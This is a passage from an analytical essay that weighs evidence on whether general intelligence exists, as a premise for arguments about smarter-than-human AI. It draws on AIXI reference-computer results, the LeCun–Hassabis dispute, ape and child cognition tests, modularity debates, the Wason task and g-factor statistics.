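This is good evidence that one design can learn from many kinds of data. It is weaker evidence that one trained system can have many skills, since the researchers trained a separate network on each table. People also tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and patterns may be harder to find in unsolved scientific problems. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have limits. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many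 simple algorithms.

### Dependence on the reference computer

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight, which prevents the tie between all agents found in no-free-lunch theorems. But the weights depend on the choice of reference computer, and Hutter later helped to prove that, without restrictions on that computer, the choice can completely change how agents rank.

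Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, considered an environment in which one choice of first action brings full reward for ever and the other brings none. Suppose this environment's program on the reference computer is so short that the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, leaving 0.1% for all others. An agent that happens to start with the rewarded action scores more than 0.999, while one that starts with the other action scores less than 0.001, however well it performs in every other environment.

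They proved that for any agent a computer program could implement, even one that does nothing, some reference computer gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own reference computer, can score close to zero on another.

Prediction depends much less on the choice of reference computer. When a learner that favours short programs predicts a sequence of bits, changing the reference computer changes the limit on its errors by only a constant. The learner sees the right answer after each mistake, so it can recover from bad initial assumptions. An agent that has to act, however, may never find out what its other options would have led to. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" agent that starts out nearly certain that leaving its routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings reasonably high reward, the agent never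 leaves it and so never discovers its mistake.

With more exploration, a modified agent called BayesExp approaches the best available average reward in the long run, whichever reference computer its designer chose. However, it must take some actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also approach the best available reward by falling into a trap, where even the best available reward may be very low.

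Leike and Hutter considered the reference computers in their constructions unnatural, but had no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Their result is a serious problem for any attempt to rank all possible minds on one neutral scale. It matters much less for comparing minds within one world. Humans and gorillas live under the same physical laws, so we can observe that only humans build hospitals without choosing a reference computer.

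### LeCun and Hassabis

Many of the same ideas came up in a public dispute in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He considers human intelligence highly specialised and its apparent generality "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which computers play far better than people because people don't have enough memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

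Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He argued that such an architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

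Being an approximate Turing machine is weak evidence of generality. An old desktop computer is one too, but it can't learn surgery unless someone first writes a program that learns, because being able to run any program doesn't mean it can find the right one. Hassabis's better argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun's chess example is about how well people perform, whereas premise 3 is about how many kinds of task they can learn. People can learn chess even though it played no part in their evolution. Machines beat people at chess, which supports premise 6, that human ability is not the upper limit.

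### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult to write. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny sliver of all possible problems. This is true, but chimpanzees and chess programs are restricted to slivers too, and the general-intelligence argument requires only that the human sliver be broader.

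They also argue from finite resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy equally among N tasks, each task gets 1/N of it, and that share approaches zero as N grows. A specialist that spends the same energy on a few tasks should therefore do better at them.

The calculation is sound if every task needs separate effort, but a student who learns calculus once can use it in physics, engineering and economics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They add that tasks can also interfere with each other, which is called negative transfer. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger. In any case, the argument rules out strong performance on infinitely many unrelated tasks, which human science and engineering do not require.

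Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They expect a system that does both to fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts. They concede a good deal with that exception, because Yudkowsky's 2002 account already described general intelligence as specialised processes working together.

One of their claims does contradict premise 3. They hold that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved for but cannot reach a high level at many tasks outside it. Echolocation is a fair example of something people do badly. But people also do organic chemistry and write operating systems. Either these count as tasks humans evolved for, in which case the range is enormous, or people have adapted to tasks outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say people can do or quickly learn a wide range of things.

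They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. The proposal is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and the use of human intelligence as the benchmark. They don't define "useful". Speed alone is also a doubtful measure because, unlike Chollet's definition, it doesn't account for what a system already knows.

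A machine that met their standard could learn to outdo the best scientists and engineers, so it could become what the general-intelligence argument calls smarter-than-human AI. LeCun's side therefore accepts the substance of premises 5 and 6, that machines could exceed human ability. LeCun expects this to take longer than many of his opponents do, and he doubts that language models will achieve it. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but that concerns the danger from such machines rather than their ability.

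Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to build strong specialists and, where necessary, combine them into larger systems. The general-intelligence argument doesn't require a single network, so a coordinated group of specialists would also count, as long as it could learn a new science for which nobody had built a specialist.

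## Comparisons between humans and other animals

Researchers can compare humans and chimpanzees by giving them the same problems. If reasoning made humans dominant and that reasoning is general, as premises 2 and 3 claim, humans should do better than chimpanzees at many unrelated kinds of problem. The best-known experiment on this question tested very young children and found that they had a clear advantage in only one kind.

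### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested two hypotheses. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains improved human memory, learning and planning in general, so children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from other people, and children use these skills to learn everything else. If so, children at some early age should match apes in dealing with objects but outperform them in dealing with people.

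The researchers gave 16 tasks, called the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten of the tasks were physical, such as following a hidden treat while cups changed places, or using a stick to pull in food. The six social tasks included copying someone's solution to a problem and working out which cup a person was trying to open. These were the average shares of correct responses:

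| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (what others see and want) | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

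Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results supported the cultural hypothesis but not the general one. In their view, a two-year-old still understands objects much as the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees did about six million years ago.

Children and chimpanzees had about the same average score on physical tasks, but their results on individual tasks differed. Children did significantly better on four of the ten and chimpanzees on three. When they had to tell from a rattle which cup held food, children chose correctly 85% of the time and chimpanzees 61%. But only 23% of the children managed to use the stick, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees. Each participant had just one attempt at the stick task, yet it makes up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, the children's average for causality would be about 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%, and the children would lead on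 physical tasks overall by about 73% to 67%. The children's lead on social tasks also depends heavily on one task, social learning, without which it would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. Dropping tasks after seeing the results can't settle how the two groups compare, but it shows how much the equal physical scores depend on the toddlers' difficulty with the stick.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on most of the causality tasks and offered another possible explanation. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour. They suspected that this ability, which would be much broader than social skill, evolved first for understanding people.

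### Monkeys, ravens and problems with the tests

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times as old as the children. Testing human adults would remove the age mismatch, but adults have had years of schooling, and nobody could tell how much of their advantage came from biology. Toddlers haven't been to school, but their brains are immature, so this experiment would miss any general ability that develops after the age of two and a half.

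People also designed and administered the tests, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that whether the other participant was human or ape had made no significant difference in earlier studies, and that the children were shyer than the apes. They also mentioned that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People have bred dogs to live with them, so a high social score may partly reflect a readiness to respond to human cues, which has not led dogs to develop technology.

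Tests of other species raised more doubts. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports tests of 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The lineages of these monkeys and apes split 24 to 29 million years ago, and the monkeys have smaller brains relative to their bodies. Even so, chimpanzees outperformed the macaques only on space and causality, and the baboons only on causality. The difference in causality came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. On theory of mind, the macaques scored 59%, significantly better than either ape species.

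Schmitt and colleagues saw these results as support for unusually fast social evolution in the human line. But they also warned that the physical tasks may have been too easy to separate the species and the social ones too hard. An animal can follow someone's gaze by reflex, without any idea of what that person sees. This warning weakens the original finding considerably, because if the tests can barely distinguish a chimpanzee from a macaque, they may also miss real differences between a chimpanzee and a child.

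Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tests for eight ravens, which chose by pecking. Even at four months old, the ravens did about as well as the apes in most areas, though worse on spatial tasks. The sample was small, and the evidence that the gap between species varied by area was borderline (p = 0.059, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). In an earlier study, four species of parrot, also reputed to be intelligent, had scored at around chance level. Pika and colleagues suggest that upbringing may explain the difference. The two people who raised the ravens also tested them, whereas the parrots' testers had not raised them.

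The distinction between social and physical tasks is in doubt. Pika and colleagues describe a statistical reanalysis of the original scores for children and chimpanzees that did not find this division, but found that the spatial tasks grouped together.

### A general increase in information capacity

In 2024 Cantlon and Piantadosi argued in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that the human advantage over other animals is general. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information per unit of time a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They propose that genetic changes increased this capacity throughout the human brain, which made language, mathematics, complex tools and reasoning about other minds possible.

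Their targets are "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human uniqueness to one special adaptation such as grammar or imitation. An adaptation for grammar would not explain human skill with tools, and each theory picks a different adaptation. Cantlon and Piantadosi's own theory makes three predictions:

- Other species should have some success at the tasks that supposedly only humans can do.
- Humans should do better than other species even at very simple learning and memory tasks.
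- A modest increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of ability.

Other animals partly succeed at many things humans can do. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, although they rarely use one tool to make another. In a puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages, but only children solved the third. In another study, a child and a bonobo learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he could express. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse, but had trouble with longer requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

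This fits the theory, but it would fit most other theories too. A specialised human ability for grammar would also have evolved from something simpler, so apes might well have part of it.

The second prediction is more demanding, and the differences in simple learning are large. In one task, learners had to pick the odd one out among three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. (203 is about an eleventh of the chimpanzees' number, not a fifth as Cantlon and Piantadosi write.) On a task of telling sequences apart, people reached 90% accuracy in 30 trials and macaques in 400. Memories also fade about three times faster in monkeys than in people, and about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys.

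Wooden blocks played no part in human evolution, so a special adaptation probably doesn't explain the children's speed. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that instruction explains some of it, and adults can use words to help them remember a sequence. In some tasks, humans don't do much better than other animals. After a year of practice, chimpanzees were about as good as people at recalling the positions of five numerals shown for less than a second. With six numerals, chimpanzees were right 65% of the time and people 80%.

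A bigger weakness is that the theory has no single measure of capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people can remember 50 times as much as baboons, yet conclude that evolution "doubled" human information processing. These two figures measure different quantities, and neither is a general score for a species. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to explain any human advantage by saying the task must have needed more capacity.

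### How a difference of degree could produce new kinds of thought

The third prediction is the most important for the general-intelligence argument, because chimpanzees do no physics at all, rather than a little. Cantlon and Piantadosi explain how a gradual increase could produce such an all-or-nothing difference.

A learner that can hold only three items in mind sees A, B, A and cannot tell that AB is about to repeat. If it can hold a fourth item, it can see ABAB and replace the list with a rule, "AB twice", which it can then extend to longer sequences. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to find the shortest program that would generate each possible sequence. For very short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Rules became useful once memory could hold more than about four or five items.

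Many important rules in human thought involve at least four items. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar", for example, has four parts, and nobody can grasp it from only three. A learner who can consider four items at once instead of three can therefore understand analogies as a class.

They also cite a theorem about computer memory. A machine with a fixed number of memory states can check whether a string is "ab" repeated, but not whether a run of a's of any length is followed by exactly as many b's, because that requires counting without limit. The theorem states that if a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, it can recognise only the patterns that a fixed memory could handle. Once memory grows faster than that, the machine can recognise new kinds of pattern. The theorem illustrates a threshold well, but it can't show that human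 evolution crossed one, because every real brain has finite memory.

Children's development provides more direct evidence. Between the ages of about three and five, most children learn to pass false-belief tests, in which they predict that someone will act on a mistaken belief. Their ability to handle several relations at once, measured with tasks that don't involve reasoning about minds, accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in their scores. This suggests that even theory of mind depends on general capacity. But much else develops during those years, so the correlation doesn't prove that capacity is the cause.

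The information-capacity theory can explain why toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks. The children were two and a half, and Cantlon and Piantadosi say the important increase in capacity comes at around three. They also argue that learning by watching needs extra capacity, because the demonstrator sets the pace. However, the children were twice as likely as chimpanzees to follow a person's gaze (45% against 22%), which needs hardly any memory. An early interest in other people, combined with a general capacity that grows later, would explain the results better than either alone.

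Cantlon and Piantadosi compare human evolution with the development of AI. In speech recognition, chess and computer vision, experts once tried to build in specialised knowledge of the field, but simpler, more general methods with more computing power eventually did better. If human intelligence evolved in a similar way, there may be no special human ingredient for engineers to discover. The comparison shows that this kind of development can work, but it isn't evidence about what happened to human ancestors.

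### A common factor in animal test scores

If animals that do well on one test tend to do well on others, the pattern that the g factor summarizes in people, general ability may be much older than the human species.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, assumed that animal minds are collections of specialised adaptations unless the evidence suggests otherwise. A digging wasp, for example, measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside, and if it is interrupted, it has to start the whole routine again. General intelligence should be harder to evolve than a routine like this, because learning is slow, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that works things out for itself may reach a useless answer. Burkart and colleagues nevertheless judged the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence.

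Burkart and colleagues cautioned that a common factor in animals' test scores might not reflect a single underlying ability. Separate abilities might help each other develop as an animal grows up, which would make the scores rise together. They proposed further tests to rule out such explanations, and found that researchers had done far more of this work with rodents than with primates.

They also distinguished two kinds of module. A primary module, such as the wasp's routine, develops automatically and always has the same content. A secondary module is a skill that someone has learned and practised until it became automatic, such as driving. The fact that an adult's skill is fast and automatic therefore does not show that it evolved.

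The results for chimpanzees conflict. Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that correlational analyses of the experiment with children and apes found no g factor. Yet in all three species, individuals who were better at resisting an impulsive choice also did better on the physical tasks, though not on the social ones. For *Chimpanzee Intelligence Is Heritable*, Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer (2014) gave 99 captive chimpanzees a version of the same tests. They found that some abilities were heritable and others were not, and that some genes seemed to affect more than one ability. This could mean that chimpanzees have a general ability, or only that one gene can influence several separate abilities.

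*How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-human Animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At the average correlation, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another. Poirier and colleagues criticise the common practice of condensing many scores into a few components because it can be misleading. Six tests that all correlated at 0.185 would still have a main component that accounted for about a third of the total variation, which sounds much more impressive than 3%. However, animal tests often have few trials, and chance variation in the scores makes the correlations look weaker than they are.

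The evidence for a common factor in animals is positive but weak. Stronger evidence would support premise 4, since evolution would have had a general ability to build on and might only have had to increase it. But chimpanzees would then have general intelligence too, and humans would differ from them in degree.

### How much had to change

Premise 4 rests partly on MIRI's view that humans and chimpanzees separated too recently for many new modules to evolve. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers gave the test battery to 34 bonobos and compared the results with those of the 106 chimpanzees. Bonobos did better on theory of mind, chimpanzees did better on tools and causality, and the two species were similar on the other four scales. The differences remained when the researchers used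 only the 34 chimpanzees who best matched the bonobos in age and sex. They also fit how the animals live, since wild chimpanzees depend much more on tools and bonobos are more tolerant of each other.

These two species separated only one to two million years ago, so evolution seems able to adjust particular skills in a third or less of the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. The short time alone is therefore not enough to establish that the human changes were general, although it doesn't follow that evolution could build a whole language module in that time.

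Brain anatomy is better evidence for a general change. Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report that most regions of the cortex expanded. Even the prefrontal cortex, which some researchers had considered qualitatively different in humans, seems mostly to have grown along with the rest. The number of cortical neurons depends on how many progenitor cells an embryo has and how long they produce neurons, which is longer in humans than in other primates. In a simplified case where every progenitor cell divides in two each round, two extra rounds would quadruple the number of cells. A small change in timing could therefore have a large effect throughout the cortex.

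Neuron counts also help to explain the ravens' scores. Pika and colleagues note that songbird and parrot brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. But neuron counts can't be the whole explanation. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex* that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice the human number. The whale may have ability that goes unused because it has no hands and can't light a fire, or its neurons may serve different functions.

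The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes, plus about five million insertions and deletions. More recent genomes include long repetitive stretches that earlier methods could not read. In *Complete Sequencing of Ape Genomes* (2025), Yoo and colleagues compared apes, including humans, and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of one species' genome had no simple one-to-one match in another's. Much of this is repetitive DNA, and most of the differences probably have no effect on thinking. Nobody knows how many do affect it, so these comparisons don't settle whether a few changes were enough to produce human intelligence.

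Even if the important genetic changes were few, they could have improved many mechanisms rather than produced a single mechanism of general intelligence. For example, a mutation that makes progenitor cells divide for longer could add neurons to areas involved in vision, hearing, movement and memory, and each area may use them differently. Many genetic differences can also affect a single measurement, as thousands of variants do with height.

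A small change may also have a large effect because it builds on existing abilities. The ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already see, remember, plan a route and keep track of companions. A few mutations might have improved the connections between those abilities enough for people to learn mathematics, which would still depend on all the older systems. Anyone building such a mind from scratch would also have to reproduce those systems or find substitutes for them, and they took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

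## Studies of human minds: one general ability or many special ones

A few genetic changes could have improved many separate abilities or a single ability with many uses, and it is hard to tell which from comparisons with apes. Psychologists have looked for the answer by studying whether people facing an unfamiliar problem rely on one general mechanism or on many specialised ones working together.

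### The case for specialised mechanisms

Cosmides and Tooby, the founders of evolutionary psychology, made the best-known case for modules. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they argue that natural selection can build solutions only to problems that recurred for many generations across most of a species' range. They also argue that different problems need different solutions, since the standards that identify good food, for example, don't identify a good partner.

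Cosmides and Tooby also doubt that a purely general method could cope with the number of possibilities. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step can be carried out in ten billion ways. If specialised knowledge cuts the options to three at each step, there are only 59,049.

Some of Cosmides and Tooby's evidence comes from people who have trouble with one mental ability but not others. They describe autistic people with normal IQs who can tell which of four sweets a character is looking at, but can't infer which one he wants. Many autistic people can make such inferences, so autism is a less clear-cut example than Cosmides and Tooby suggest. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are good at inferring what other people think but struggle with very simple spatial tasks.

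They still consider people flexible, and distinguish "dedicated intelligence", which solves a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational intelligence", which finds solutions to new ones. An example of the second is that !Kung hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva, a fact too local for natural selection to have built a module around it.

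Cosmides and Tooby's explanation is that the hunter combines many specialised systems. One system might deal with animals and another with projectiles. Each handles only the kind of thing it evolved for, but the combination is new. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, they trace this idea to the psychologist William James, who thought that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

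Combining systems creates a further problem, because information that is true in one place may be false in another. Mushrooms may be safe to eat near the camp and poisonous three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind labels such information with the conditions under which it applies, using a system they call a "scope syntax". This system would also let people reason about imaginary events without mistaking them for real ones. The proposal is only a sketch, and Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody yet has a full account of how improvisation evolved.

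### General mechanisms, or a module for novelty

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that a mind with no built-in goals would be lost among endless possible actions. But they think motives such as hunger can narrow the search without dictating the solution. A hungry child can cry for a parent, copy someone who has found food, or make a plan. The child learns that one of these works when it stops the hunger.

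Chiappe and MacDonald think the general part of the mind consists largely of working memory, which controls attention and holds information while a person uses that information. Working memory takes in information from specialised systems but doesn't belong to any of them. They cite research in which scores for working memory and reasoning correlated at 0.8 to 0.9. In another study, scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing geometric patterns, correlated at 0.77 with performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires a long plan with many smaller goals. The two tests have little content in common, but both require people to keep track of several goals.

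Chiappe and MacDonald also object that a mechanism able to evaluate claims on any subject is a general mechanism, even if psychologists call it a module. This is a fair criticism of scope syntax, and it suggests that some of the dispute is about labels.

Kanazawa, in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, takes a third position, that general intelligence is itself a module for dealing with new problems. Human ancestors occasionally met a problem for which they had no instinct, such as a fire started by lightning or a flood that cut someone off from the group, and people who could reason their way out were more likely to survive. This ability was only occasionally useful until people filled the world with new things. Kanazawa also complains that Cosmides and Tooby never explain how specialised systems could combine into a general one.

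Novelty is an odd domain because it has no facts or skills of its own. A module for novelty would have to work for physics and surgery alike, so for premise 3, the module in Kanazawa's theory counts as general intelligence. But the theory makes the testable prediction that people with higher intelligence scores should be better at solving new kinds of problem and no better at problems familiar to human ancestors, such as detecting cheats.

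The two accounts also rely on very different histories. Kanazawa describes the Pleistocene, the epoch in which humans evolved, as extraordinarily stable. Chiappe and MacDonald describe unpredictable swings between forest and cold steppe, some within decades, that favoured flexible minds. Geary (2025), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, doubts that climate was the main cause, because other primates in the same regions didn't develop comparably large brains. He thinks competition between people is a more likely cause.

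### The Wason card task

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, G, 7 and 8. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other side". The answer is A and 8, because only a card with an A and some other number would break the rule. Only about 10% of people get this right, according to *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995). Most choose A and 7, or A alone.

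In another version, a police officer has to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old. Most people see that the officer needs to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman gives a success rate of over 75% for a realistic version of the task in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*

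Cosmides argued in 1989 that people have a module for detecting cheats, which works on the drinking rule but not on the rule about letters and numbers. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because people also did well with unfamiliar rules about duties and permissions, and often did badly with familiar rules that concerned neither.

Sperber and colleagues explained the results without a cheating module. They argued that most people interpret the rule as they would a remark in conversation, not as a logic problem. People draw the conclusions that come most easily, stop once the remark seems relevant enough, and then pick the cards that would test those conclusions. They infer from the rule about letters that some cards have both an A and a 7, so they check the A and the 7. The drinking rule makes them think of what it forbids, an under-age person with a beer, so they check the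 two cards that might reveal one.

A rule can make people think of the combination it forbids even when no cheating is involved. Suppose Peter asks whether there is any cheap champagne, and Mary replies, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive." Peter will take this to mean that cheap champagne doesn't exist. To check, he would correctly look at the price of the champagne and at what is in the cheap bottles. Sperber and colleagues predicted that the right wording and context could produce correct answers on any subject, and they reported four experiments in support.

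They also point to an older finding that about 60% of people succeed when the second half of an abstract rule is negative, as in "if there is an A, there is not a 7". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct cards are A and 7, so anyone who simply picks the two symbols in the rule will be right.

The two versions are also hard to compare because they ask different questions. People given the letters have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas people playing the police officer take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) asked both questions about the same rule. With either question, they could shift people towards the correct cards or towards the usual mistake.

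Cosmides, Tooby and a colleague replied that specialised mechanisms take over from ordinary comprehension when a problem involves social exchange. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, rejected this and argued that researchers had greatly overestimated the task's value for studying reasoning. If a change of context can produce the same success, the task isn't good evidence for a module for detecting cheating. But it isn't good evidence for one general mechanism either, since Sperber and colleagues allow that the processes involved may be specific to understanding language.

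### A test of Kanazawa's prediction

In *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (2011), Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues used the card task to compare individuals. They tested 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. The students judged 70 cards, one at a time, with four seconds for each. The researchers also calculated each student's g score from six measures of mental ability.

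| Kind of rule | Example | Correlation with g | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Diet soda has to be in a purple container | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Precaution | Anyone who surfs in cold water has to wear a wetsuit | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Social exchange | Anyone who borrows the motorcycle has to wash it | 0.44 | 0.51 |

As in earlier research, the students did better with precautions and social exchange than with arbitrary rules. But students with higher g scores were more accurate on all three kinds of problem, and the correlation was highest for social exchange, where Kanazawa's theory predicts none. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the correlations differ mainly because the scores for arbitrary rules were less reliable. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability, which shrinks the differences a little but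 doesn't eliminate them.

This is strong evidence against Kanazawa's prediction, at least for this kind of task, but not against modules. A module could make cheating problems easier for everyone while a more general ability still made some people better at them than others. All the students had to read short stories and answer under time pressure, so part of the correlation may reflect skill at taking tests.

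### What the g factor can and can't show

Psychologists calculate g with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of factors that could account for the correlations between many tests. Suppose a large group of people take five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If each test is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. All five tests are alike here, so each gets a weight of 1/√5, and the variance of the sum is:

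(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 5 = 3

The 5 × 1 comes from the tests themselves, and the 20 × 0.5 comes from the ten pairs of tests, each counted twice. The result, 3, is called the first eigenvalue. It is 60% of the total variance of 5. The other four eigenvalues are only 0.5 each, so one dimension stands out clearly. (Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. A factor analysis that sets aside the variance unique to each test would attribute 50% to the common factor.)

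This pattern would appear if everyone had a certain amount of one general ability and used it in all five tests, but several other arrangements would also produce it.

The first alternative is **sampling theory**, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. If the mind had 1,000 tiny, unrelated abilities and each test used a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250, half of what each uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Five such tests would have a first eigenvalue of about 3, even though only about 31 abilities would be used in all five.

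In **mutualism**, a theory that van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson, for example, and a child who is good at mathematics gets more out of a science book. Burkart and colleagues raised the same possibility for animals. In a simple version with five abilities, each one ends up at:

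ability = its own potential + c × (sum of the other four abilities)

If the five potentials are unrelated and vary equally, a c of only about 0.13 makes every pair of abilities correlate at 0.5. There is no general ability at the start, and the correlations appear as the child develops.

Kovacs and Conway's **process overlap theory** (2016) is closer to Chiappe and MacDonald's view. It holds that every test requires some processes specific to its subject and some that many tests share, such as controlling attention and keeping track of goals. Someone who loses track of the goal will fail at both a pattern puzzle and a long calculation, however good they are at geometry or arithmetic. People who score well on one test therefore tend to score well on others, even though the shared processes are separate from one another.

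Kaufman and colleagues mention harmful mutations as another possible cause, since they may affect many mechanisms at once. Similarly, a badly maintained car tends to have worse-than-average brakes, lights and heating, though no single part does the work of all three.

Factor analysis alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they can all produce the same correlations. Kaufman and colleagues think that several mechanisms lie behind g. Geary suggests that g may be only a summary, and that two people could reach the same score with different strengths and weaknesses. Even working memory, the leading candidate for a shared mechanism, had the lowest loading (roughly, its correlation with g) in Kaufman and colleagues' data, at 0.31 compared with 0.83 for completing patterns. But they used only one test of working memory, and other researchers have found much closer connections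 between working memory and reasoning.

### Brain imaging and brain damage

Brain scans show that some of the same areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, become active during many kinds of difficult task. Neuroscientists call these areas the **multiple-demand network**. According to *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, the network's activity is related to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying much on existing knowledge. Studies of people with brain damage are better evidence of what reasoning requires, because an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

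*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* tested 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people on an advanced version of Raven's test. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and damage on the right had a greater effect than damage on the left. A smaller study, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, also found lower scores in frontal patients but no significant difference between left and right. The larger study supports a special role for the frontal lobes but gives less support to the idea that the parietal part of the network is equally important.

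Frontal damage often leaves IQ scores intact, which seems to contradict these results. *Binet's Error* describes the neuroscientist John Duncan's explanation that IQ tests also measure crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge and skills. In research cited by Chiappe and MacDonald, frontal patients scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence than healthy people with similar crystallised scores. Some frontal patients also understand an instruction but fail to act on it, which Duncan calls goal neglect.

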